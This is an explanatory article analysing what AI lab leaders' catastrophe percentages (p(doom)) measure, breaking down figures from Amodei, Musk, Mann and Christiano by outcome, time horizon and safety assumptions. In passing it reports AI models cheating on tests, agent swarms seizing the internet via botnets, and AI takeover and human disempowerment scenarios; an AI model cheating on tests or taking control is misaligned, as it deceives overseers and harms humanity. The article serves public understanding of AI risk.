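# What frontier lab leaders' catastrophe percentages actually estimate

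## What is a catastrophe percentage, and which lab leaders have given one?

On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom) number". Amodei said he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In the reported exchange, he did not say which outcomes he would count, how soon they would have to happen, or whether he was allowing for future efforts to prevent them.

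A catastrophe percentage is one person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence leads to disaster on the scale of civilization or all of humanity. Several people who run frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) have given one, mostly in interviews and on podcasts. Such a number is informally called p(doom), after the notation P(X) for the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler was presumably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. It remained slang among those people and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, began to warn the public about AI.

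Many more people learned of these percentages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Reporters then looked for earlier estimates from the heads of the labs and reported them alongside Hubinger's.

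"Doom" has no agreed definition. Axios's article on the 2025 interview explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". According to Axios's social media post about the same exchange, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, VandeHei asked how likely it was that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's writer took Amodei to mean something broader still, including badly misused AI and threats to societal systems. A year later, Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined the term only as human extinction.

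### Credence and conditional probability

Philosophers call a number like Amodei's a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. An insurer can calculate how often car accidents happen by counting them, but nobody can rerun this century and count the disasters. A credence of 25% therefore means only that the speaker finds the outcome about as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled deck.

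A conditional probability is a credence in one thing, supposing that something else is true. It is written P(outcome | condition), where the bar means "given". The condition can make a large difference. Suppose Anna is planning a Saturday picnic that only rain can spoil. She thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and, whatever the forecast, a 50% chance that a friend will bring a tent. If it rains, she thinks the picnic has an 80% chance of failing without a tent and a 10% chance with one.

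How likely is the picnic to fail? Anna has four honest answers:

- 80%, if she supposes that it rains and that there is no tent;
- 24%, if she supposes only that there is no tent (0.3 × 0.8);
- 3%, if she supposes that the friend brings the tent (0.3 × 0.1);
- 13.5%, if she supposes nothing and weighs both possibilities about the tent (0.3 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1)).

Her beliefs are the same in all four, but the largest answer is more than 25 times the smallest. A friend who hears only "3%" or only "80%" will get the wrong idea of what Anna expects on Saturday.

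### The parts of a complete estimate

An estimate of AI catastrophe needs the same kind of detail before anyone can compare it with another person's. Whoever gives it has to specify the outcome, the time horizon, and the assumptions about whether advanced AI gets built and how much people do about safety.

The outcome comes in several sizes. Extinction is the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but irreversibly lose control over their future. Both are kinds of existential catastrophe, which also takes in any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A broad catastrophe is any very bad large-scale outcome, including ones that humanity could recover from. These categories nest, so one person's credences have to obey

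P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe) ≤ P(broad catastrophe).

Someone who gives 25% for a broad catastrophe may therefore put the probability of extinction anywhere from 0 to 25%.

The time horizon is the period within which the outcome must happen for the estimate to count it. The next century includes the next decade, so a person's figure for the century can't be lower than their figure for the decade, and it may be much higher. Someone who expects today's type of AI to stall, and a later type to be very hard to control, could without contradiction give a very low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

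Then there is the supposition that advanced AI arrives at all. The two usual candidates are artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If we leave aside catastrophes from weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI is built) × P(catastrophe | AGI is built).

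Someone who sees a 50% chance that anyone builds AGI within the period, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, can give either 10% as an unconditional estimate or 20% as an estimate conditional on AGI being built.

Assumptions about safety work change an estimate the way the tent changes Anna's. The no-further-effort risk is the risk if nobody does more about safety than they are doing now (her 24%). The residual risk is what remains if people carry out the safety measures they plan (her 3%). An all-things-considered estimate allows for whatever the speaker expects people to do (her 13.5%). A lab leader who trusts the lab's safety research could think the no-further-effort risk is very high and still give a reporter a small number.

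Hubinger's one-line post covers more of this list than most estimates do. It specifies the outcome ("kill all humans") and the time horizon ("within the next decade"), but not whether he assumed superintelligence would be built or what he assumed about safety work.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, made the case that the shorthand hides these differences. King listed four things that people might mean by it:

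- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
- the probability that, given AGI, we die shortly afterwards;
- the probability that, given superintelligence, we die shortly afterwards.

King ended the list with "Like 10 other things." In a footnote, King added that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, and that many people stretch the term to include nuclear war and climate change. King objected partly because the term leads to wasted argument. Two people with different numbers may disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI, how fast AGI would turn into superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence is to align, and nobody can tell which from the numbers alone.

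One reader of the essay proposed splitting the number into p(agi) and p(doom | agi), the two factors in the product above. Another pointed out an ambiguity missing from King's list. Because p(doom) is not conditional on anything people do about the risk, it sounds fixed, although effective global regulation might lower it a lot. A third thought that the distinctions between periods sometimes matter little. In the classic scenario where AGI improves itself very quickly and gains a decisive advantage, nearly all of the danger falls in the few years after AGI, so the probability of doom in those years is close to the probability of doom overall. This argument is right, but it only addresses differences in timing. The probability of doom if AGI is built can still differ from the probability of doom whether or not it is built, and the same commenter noted that people now worry about a much greater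 variety of scenarios.

### What the lab leaders have said

Here, a lab leader is a chief executive, co-founder or chief scientist of a frontier lab, or the head of its parent company. This excludes Hubinger. In the table, "stated" means that the speaker's words, or a question whose wording he adopted, specify that part of the estimate. Musk has two rows because his latest figure came with different wording.

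| Speaker | Role | First said | Figure or phrase | Outcome | Time horizon | Whether advanced AI is built | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Before September 2025; repeated 17 September 2025 | 25%, "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which owns xAI | By September 2025 | 10–20% | stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
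| Elon Musk | As above | 23 September 2026 | 10% risk of being "replaced" | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | May 2011 | 5–50% | stated | stated | stated | not stated |
| Benjamin Mann | Co-founder, Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low"; no number | stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
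| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | "worth researching really carefully"; no number | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | June 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high"; no number | not stated | not stated | not stated | stated |

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still between 10% and 20%. According to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the interview, Musk did not dispute the range, which she had introduced, and said yes when she asked if he would board a rocket with those odds of blowing up. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) omits the lower figure and has him accepting a "20% Chance of AI Annihilation". In September Senator Ted Cruz gave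 a second-hand account, recalling that Musk had told him 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

Two weeks after that, Musk gave a single figure instead of a range. Speaking to the finance channel of Chinese state television on 23 September, he said he wanted to focus on the optimistic outlook, which he put at 90%, but that nobody should ignore the 10% risk of being "replaced". That word is translated from the Chinese transcript in 陈 (2026), *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*, and Musk's original English may have been different. A Russian article from Life.ru, *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), gave the same 10% as the probability of a "negative scenario", which is much vaguer. It is unclear from the transcript whether Musk had become more hopeful since July, was rounding, or had another outcome in mind.

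Altman has avoided giving a number. When a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him in July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he called the odds "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). That autumn, he told Alyson Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. The 10% is a limit on what he would tolerate, so listing it as his estimate would be a mistake.

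The deadline attached to the 10% in that conversation also seems to have changed as people repeated the figure. Shontell's article attributes the phrase about the end of the decade to Coxon's resignation letter, and the odds of more than one in ten to Anthropic's head of alignment. Hubinger's period was "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes his post word for word, then a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Cutting the period to about a third while keeping the same probability makes the claim much more alarming than Hubinger's.

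Amodei issued a new warning in September 2026 without a percentage. Jason Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Amodei worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within 6 to 12 months, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This warning is fairly definite about the outcome and the period, which his 25% largely leaves open.

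### How lists drop the qualifiers

Most people see these figures in lists. One of the fullest is in Wikipedia's article on p(doom), which lists 39 people, including Nobel laureates and a live streamer, with their estimates in a single column and any definitions in footnotes. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, appear to agree because both are listed at 50%, but the footnotes define their figures differently. Christiano's is the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, and he gives only about 20% to extinction. Irving's is conditional on somebody creating superintelligence.

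Some entries are not the estimates that the column is meant to list. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has the entry "10–90%", which is the range of opinions he considers reasonable. In the source passage, he said he has little sympathy for anyone whose odds of an AI takeover, in the scenario he was discussing, fall below 10% or above 90%. Altman and Hassabis both have ">0%". According to the notes, the editors converted these entries from verbal statements, "Big enough to take seriously" for Altman and "Worth researching really carefully" for Hassabis. Both phrases suggest rather more than a probability above zero.

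The rows for Amodei, Musk, Legg and Mann have no explanatory note. Legg's row also has the wrong date. The table gives 23 May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the source, but the source is a written question-and-answer session on LessWrong from 17 May 2011. This makes a figure from before the era of large language models look recent. Mann's row has the same error, but its date is off by only two days.

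Wikipedia's table lists 10–25% for Amodei, dated 17 September 2025, and cites the Axios article on VandeHei's interview. That article gives only 25% and says Amodei had given that figure before. The range appears elsewhere, including in Axios in September 2026, but the cited article doesn't include the 10% figure.

Journalists' shorter lists leave out more, since they have no footnotes. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Shontell (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Musk's figure had hovered between 10% and 20%, and that Amodei's was "slightly higher at 10% to 25%". That comparison holds only if both men are estimating the same thing. If Musk's range is for the end of humanity, and Amodei's "really, really badly" includes disasters that people survive, then Amodei could think extinction less likely than Musk does and still give the higher number.

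## Which outcomes do the figures count: extinction, loss of control or something broader?

The wording of each statement narrows down a little which outcomes its figure could cover. Amodei has publicly given a probability on at least three occasions, describing the outcome differently each time.

### Amodei: "wrong", "catastrophically wrong", "really, really badly"

At a conference in Utah on 10 July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about the existential risks of AI. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei sorted his worries into three groups. The short-term risks were things like bias and misinformation. Within a couple of years, he thought, people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that had become better at science, engineering and biology. In the long term, he worried about models that act on their own and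 are hard to stop or control, and he placed existential risk at "the extreme end of that".

Kahn then asked whether Amodei was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". "This" could mean the long-term group, all three groups, or AI in general. AI in general seems the most natural reading, since Kahn had asked about his overall outlook.

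Amodei had already used the phrase in July 2017, when he put the fear that AGI could destroy humanity "at the extreme end", according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of dated quotations from a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In both years he treated the destruction of humanity as one end of a range of bad outcomes. This is some evidence that extinction is only part of what he means by AI going wrong, though it doesn't show how large a part.

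Amodei was more specific in an interview on the software investor Logan Bartlett's podcast. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) dates the interview to 6 October 2023. He put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. That wording rules out a bad recession or a wave of fraud, but it doesn't specify how many people die or whether the damage is permanent. It covers human extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship in which hardly anyone dies, and a pandemic as severe as the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's population or more and from which Europe recovered. The 2023 range is therefore an estimate for a broad catastrophe, unless Amodei privately had something narrower in mind.

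The episode's chapter list, which AIPressRoom reprinted, is weak evidence for this, because its titles are the producers' and not Amodei's. "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts at 59:25, and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts almost 39 minutes later, just before "Misuse of AI". If Amodei gave his range in the catastrophe chapter, as its title suggests, he was not answering the question about destroying humanity.

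Journalists soon narrowed the outcome to human extinction. NewsBusters opened its article with a "one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity", then quoted Amodei's own words. The headline of TheBlaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* said he had admitted to a one in four chance of "destroying humanity", a description the article took from the *Daily Mail*. Both descriptions left out the 10% at the low end of his range. The title of Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* refers to extinction, but the piece kept his wording and both ends of the range.

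The September 2025 statement has the least definite wording of the three. Asked for his p(doom), Amodei said "I really hate that term", as Axios reported, and gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well" against the 25%. The reporter explained p(doom) as AI destroying humanity, and Amodei neither adopted nor corrected that definition. Because he objected to the term and chose his own words, it seems fairer to interpret his figure by those words than by the reporter's definition.

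Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that in the conversation Amodei talked about white-collar jobs vanishing within one to five years and about models that cheat on tests, and that his co-founder Jack Clark answered a question about whether Anthropic feared it was creating a monster. The article's headline gives 25% as the chance of "job losses and security risks", but the line beneath it lists job losses and national security risks separately from a 25% chance of disaster. The headline's version is hard to believe, because Amodei had been warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% and said governments should already be preparing for the disruption. Ordinary job losses can hardly be the disaster to which he gives only a 25% chance, though that disaster might include a collapse of the labour market that governments failed to deal with.

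Amodei's 25% almost certainly includes some disasters that people survive. His two percentages are a better clue than the headlines because they add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for futures that are mediocre, or bad without being terrible. If "really, really badly" meant only extinction, then a war that killed a billion people or a permanent dictatorship would count as going "really, really well", and Amodei is very unlikely to believe that. This argument assumes that he meant the two numbers to cover every possibility, but people speaking on a stage often get the second number just by subtracting the first from 100.

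Between 2023 and 2025, his figure went from "10% or 20%" to 10–25% and then to 25%, but the wording doesn't establish whether he became more pessimistic. "Really, really badly" may cover more than a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and a broader outcome has a higher probability even if his beliefs stayed the same. The size of the change is also uncertain, because Axios and others still quote the old range. Another Axios article, from September 2026, cited his 25% to show that influential people share Hubinger's view that AI could kill everyone.

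### Musk: annihilation, but not loss of control

Musk's words are closer to extinction. eWeek, a trade news site, reported that in 2024 he gave a 20% chance that AI would "destroy humanity", but did not report where he said it. In February 2025, according to ControlAI, he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80% and added that there was "only 20% chance of annihilation". The next month, Senator Cruz asked him how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%" and, when asked for a time frame, said 5 to 10 years. The range he accepted from Zanny Minton Beddoes in July 2026 had no time frame.

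Cruz and Minton Beddoes both brought up killer robots in their questions. Their interviewee had already used the word "annihilation" himself a month before Cruz asked, so the idea of extinction did not come only from the interviewers.

It is harder to tell whether he meant "annihilation" literally. His 80% for a good outcome and 20% for annihilation also add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for survivable disasters. ControlAI's quotation has an ellipsis between the two figures, so he may have said something there that changes their meaning. Axios reported that in July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good, and that he would at least like to be alive to see it "even if it wasn't going to be good". Since he contrasted "good" with "annihilation" on one occasion and with merely not good on another, he may have been using "annihilation" as a vivid word for everything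 that isn't good.

Musk's 10 to 20% doesn't seem to include loss of control. In January 2026 he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In February he said he didn't think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". ControlAI quotes both statements. If he believes both and still puts a good outcome at 80 to 90%, then humans are not in charge in most of the futures he calls good. Counting every permanent loss of control as doom would put his p(doom) far above 20%.

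His September 2026 remark about a 10% risk of being "replaced" fits his other statements better if the word means that humans are gone, as far as a translated word can be trusted. If it meant only that AI takes over the leading role while humans live on, he would be giving 10% to an outcome he had described seven months earlier as practically unavoidable.

### Mann: "X-risk or extremely bad outcome"

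On *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025, Mann put the chance of "an X-risk or extremely bad outcome" from AI somewhere between 0 and 10%, according to a machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). (X-risk means existential risk.) The host had asked for the odds that "we align AI correctly". Mann called it a really hard question with "really wide error bars" and described three possible worlds from an Anthropic blog post: alignment is basically impossible, it is easy and happens by default, or the result depends on what people do. He thought the third was the most likely. In that world, he said, things would not go well if companies simply did whatever made the most money, but he left open whether that would mean "an X-risk" or merely bad outcomes.

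The host asked how likely alignment was to succeed, and Mann instead gave the probability of disaster. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because developers could fail to align a system that then does only limited damage, and a terrorist could use a perfectly obedient system to start a pandemic. It would therefore be wrong to quote Mann as 90% confident that alignment will work.

The word "or" makes his outcome at least as broad as existential catastrophe, and "extremely bad" sets no minimum severity. His outcome seems about as broad as Amodei's "really, really badly". The gap between the two Anthropic founders, at most 10% versus 25%, is therefore hard to explain by their choice of outcome. They may simply disagree, or they may have assumed different periods or amounts of safety work.

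### The arithmetic of a combined outcome

An outcome such as "things go really, really badly" is a combination of several possible disasters, joined by "or". For any outcomes A, B and C,

max{P(A), P(B), P(C)} ≤ P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

The left side holds because the combined outcome happens whenever A, B or C does, so it is at least as likely as each of them. The right side holds because adding the probabilities double-counts futures in which both A and B happen, so the sum can be too high but is never less than the combined probability.

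Suppose someone gives 10% to AI systems escaping human control, 10% to a catastrophic war or attack aided by AI, and 15% to an economic upheaval that wrecks society. The probability that at least one of them happens is between 15% and 35%. It is 15% if the other two disasters happen only when the upheaval does, and 35% if no two of them happen together.

Reporters and readers know the total and want to know the parts. If a 25% total covers three separate outcomes, the most likely one must be at least 25% ÷ 3, or about 8.3%, but the total doesn't reveal which one that is. One person could give 24% to extinction and 1% to everything else. Another could give 1% to extinction, 4% to permanent disempowerment and 20% to disasters from which humanity recovers. Both could truthfully tell VandeHei that they see a 25% chance of things going really, really badly, even though the first considers extinction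 24 times as likely as the second does.

The table applies these bounds to the lab leaders' statements.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome, as the speaker or the question put it | Probability of extinction that the words allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10% or 20% | "this will go wrong" | 0–20% |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 0–25% |
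| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | "really, really badly" | 0–25% |
| Musk, February 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | 20% if literal; 0–20% if it stands for every bad outcome |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | "killer robots annihilating humanity" | at least 10–20% if literal, since robots are only one way for AI to kill everyone |
| Musk, September 2026 | 10% | being "replaced" | 10% if it means that humans are gone; otherwise 0–10% |
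| Mann, July 2025 | 0–10% | "X-risk or extremely bad outcome" | 0–10% |

Amodei's estimates imply a maximum for the probability he gives to extinction, but no minimum. Musk's imply a minimum only if "annihilation" is taken literally.

### One person's beliefs, three very different numbers

No lab leader has published a breakdown of their figure by outcome, but Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, has. His estimates show how much one person's answer can depend on the outcome being counted. Fortune (2023) reported that on the podcast *Bankless* in April 2023, he gave a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Some listeners misunderstood him, so he set out his estimates in a post called *My views on "doom"*.

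He gave three main figures there:

- 22% for an AI takeover;
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, which he defined as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete;
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly ruined its future within the same ten years, which Wikipedia's list rounds to 50%.

Adding up Christiano's estimates would give 88%, which is meaningless because the outcomes overlap. The forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the smaller estimates behind them. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for humans building AI that takes over and 7% for humans building AI that does not take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The chance of a takeover or mass death is therefore 31%,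 which is 22% plus 20% minus the 11% counted in both.

Christiano then added 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way during a period of very fast technological change. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* has his examples, which are "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". That brings the total to 46%. Rearranged by how many people survive, the same numbers look like this:

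| | Most humans die within ten years | At least half survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
| Future ruined in some other way | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Futures in which at least half of humanity is still alive after ten years account for 26 of the 46 percentage points, or 57%. The probability of "doom" can therefore be much higher than the probability of most people dying. Christiano thought humans might survive an AI takeover mainly because the AI systems might care about them a little, but the survivors would still have permanently lost control over their future. The 15% covers a wider mix of outcomes. For example, a permanent dystopia under a human dictator is an existential catastrophe even if AI is not in charge.

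Christiano did not limit the table's 22% to ten years, though he later said that almost all of the takeover risk falls within them. One of his readers pointed out that some of the people who survive the first decade of a takeover might die later, so the 11% in the middle column does not imply long-term survival. The 20% is his probability that "most humans" die, by which he meant more than half. His probability of extinction is therefore at most 20%, and presumably lower, though people repeat the 20% as if it were that probability. He asked readers not to take any of the figures as precise, and said that his answer might be 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another.

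How Amodei's 25% compares with these figures depends on what it covers. If it covers only extinction, Amodei is more pessimistic than Christiano, who gives extinction no more than 20%. If it covers every way of irreversibly ruining the future, Amodei is much more optimistic, because Christiano's figure for that is 46%. As an illustration, if Amodei's total divided in the same proportions as Christiano's, about 11 of his 25 points would be for the death of most humans, but nobody has reported Amodei giving such a breakdown.

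The gap between outcomes can be wider still. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an anonymous computer scientist on the alignment team of a major AI lab, who gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. These add up to 110%, so the researcher must be counting at least 10 percentage points of the extinction risk as disempowerment too. That leaves a 60% to 75% chance of disempowerment with survivors. A list of p(doom) figures could put this person at 25%, level with Amodei, or at 85%, among the best-known pessimists.

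Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, gave different probabilities for different definitions of doom. Replying in June 2023 to a forum question, *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, he put p(doom) in the single digits if it meant that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. He gave a higher probability, especially over very long periods, if it meant extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

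### Does mild disempowerment count as doom?

Even people who agree that permanent disempowerment can be a catastrophe disagree about how bad it has to be to count as one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If superintelligent AI systems took over, left humanity the Solar System to live in comfortably and for good, and kept everything else, humanity would lose nearly all of its potential, because the part of the universe that a spacefaring civilization could reach contains about 4 billion galaxies. On a strict reading of the definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, although nobody would have died and everyone may be better off than today.

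Some writers on AI risk accept this consequence. They argue that humans are the only intelligent species we know of, so a large share of those galaxies is ours by default, and that nothing forces us to hand them over to machines. If they are right, someone can have a modest p(doom) and still expect a very bleak future. They might give 20% to extinction and other horrors, and another 70% to a comfortable existence in one small corner of the universe. They could then tell a journalist 20%, even though their probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense was 90%.

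Others find it absurd to put the loss of galaxies nobody has visited in the same category as the death of everyone alive. Most people judge a future by comparing it with the present, and by that standard a safe and prosperous Solar System is a good result. They also point out that "existential", in ordinary English, refers to a threat to something's existence. A government that calls a war existential means that the country might be destroyed, and would seem dishonest if it meant only slower growth.

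People also disagree about what Bostrom's definition covers. It refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. If AI systems had good values and built a flourishing civilization among the stars, they might fulfill the potential of Earth-originating life without humans in charge. Many of those who would happily settle for the Solar System would probably change their minds if the AI made the rest of the universe worthless. Barnett applies similar reasoning to extinction itself. In a June 2025 quotation that ControlAI includes, he accepted that human extinction would be bad for the people alive at the time, but said it would not be "a total moral catastrophe", because AI minds would take our place and have moral value of their own.

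The definition would matter little if mild disempowerment were very unlikely, and some people think it is. They doubt that an AI that seized the universe would carefully respect human boundaries, since humans have wiped out many species that were in their way. The counterargument is that a superintelligence could leave humans one star out of billions of galaxies and give up almost nothing, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them, whereas sharing the universe equally would mean giving up a great deal. This makes survival with a tiny share more plausible than it first sounds, but only if the AI has that slight concern, and nobody knows how likely that is. Someone who finds the counterargument convincing may think mild disempowerment is the most likely future, and their p(doom) will depend mostly on whether they count it as doom.

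Of the lab leaders' figures, Musk's would change most with the definition, because he expects humans to lose control and the outcome to be good anyway. Mann's figure also depends on the definition. His ceiling of 10% is a fairly ordinary view if by "X-risk" he meant extinction. If he meant it in Bostrom's sense, he was at least 90% confident that AI will not deprive humanity of most of its potential, a far more optimistic claim that few people who worry about AI would make.

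## Do the figures assume that safety work succeeds?

Amodei's 25% depends on what he assumed people would do about the risk, so even a complete list of the outcomes it covers would not make it comparable with anyone else's figure. It could be an all-things-considered estimate (13.5% for Anna's picnic), a residual risk (3%) or a no-further-effort risk (24%). It could also be the difference that one lab makes, P(catastrophe | the lab exists) − P(catastrophe | the lab does not exist), which is negative if the lab makes the world safer.

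A reporter who asks for a p(doom) presumably wants the all-things-considered estimate, but a lab leader may have something else in mind. A leader campaigning for regulation will naturally think about what happens without it, and one defending a new model will think about what happens if the safeguards work. Critics who ask Anthropic why it is building something it considers so dangerous care most about how much difference one lab makes to the risk.

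### What a total reveals about its parts

Let C stand for a catastrophe and E for safety efforts going as planned. An all-things-considered estimate is then a weighted average of two conditional estimates:

P(C) = P(C | E) × P(E) + P(C | not E) × P(not E).

E has to describe what people do, not how things turn out. If "going as planned" meant that the efforts prevent a catastrophe, P(C | E) would be zero by definition. Here it means, for example, that developers finish their tests and hold back models that fail them. A catastrophe can still happen because the plan may not be good enough.

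Suppose someone is 75% confident that safety efforts will go as planned, and gives a total of 25%. All of these combinations fit:

| Risk if safety efforts go as planned | Risk if they do not | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 25% = 25% |
| 15% | 55% | 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 55% = 25% |
| 5% | 85% | 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 85% = 25% |
| 0% | 100% | 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 100% = 25% |

Safety work has no effect in the top row, while in the bottom row it determines whether a catastrophe happens. Readers can infer little about either branch from the total, even though P(E) is known here, and in practice P(E) is usually unknown too.

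A total of 25% does rule out some combinations of estimates. If someone is 90% sure that people will follow the safety plan, the futures in which they don't can contribute at most 10 percentage points, even if catastrophe is certain in them. The remaining 15 points must come from futures in which people follow the plan, so the residual risk in those futures must be at least 15 ÷ 90, or about 17%. It would be inconsistent for that person to also think that the plan cuts the risk to 5%.

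"Not E" also covers more than the case where nobody does anything further, since it includes plans that people carry out late or only in part. A person who gives 55% for "not E" may well give a higher figure for the case of no further effort.

### An estimate with its assumption attached

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided this ambiguity in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from any cause. He explained that these best guesses allowed for the serious efforts he expected people to make as the dangers grew. His estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at their current levels.

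For all the risks combined, he compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said he expected people to remove one of them before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that puts the risk at about one in three if people make no further effort to reduce it, and one in six once the effort he expects is included.

Ord did not split his figure for AI in the same way. If the efforts he expected also halve the risk from AI, his one in ten implies a risk of one in five without those efforts. The same beliefs could then put him at the bottom of Amodei's 10 to 25% range or near the top, depending on which number he published.

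A no-further-effort figure also goes out of date faster than the others. Far fewer people worked on AI safety in 2020 than do now, so "no more than at present" meant much less safety work then. Two such figures from different years can therefore differ even if the speakers agree about everything.

### What Amodei's statements imply

Right after his "maybe 10% or 20%" in July 2023, Amodei added that "it's incumbent on us to make sure that doesn't happen", as Oreskovic reported. He therefore probably didn't mean residual risk, because people couldn't eliminate a risk that would remain even after everyone had done their duty. His remark is consistent with the other readings, because he didn't say whether the number already allowed for the chance that people would do what he asked.

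The 25% from September 2025 is a little more informative, because he also gave 75% for things going really well. The pair makes more sense as an all-things-considered estimate than as one that assumes no further safety effort. If it assumed no further effort, he would be giving three-to-one odds that things go really well even if nobody does any more about safety. It would be strange for him to believe that, since, according to Axios, he considers "getting real" about the potential problems key to a good outcome.

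Amodei adds conditions in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail", but thought it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. In a passage reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the risks can be overcome "if we act decisively and carefully", and that he would even call the odds good.

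This is a conditional estimate without a number. He considers the risk acceptably low given E, roughly, and P(E) very unclear. Reporters who received the essay in advance emphasized the risk without E. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as warning of a "real danger" of civilization-scale damage "absent smart, speedy intervention".

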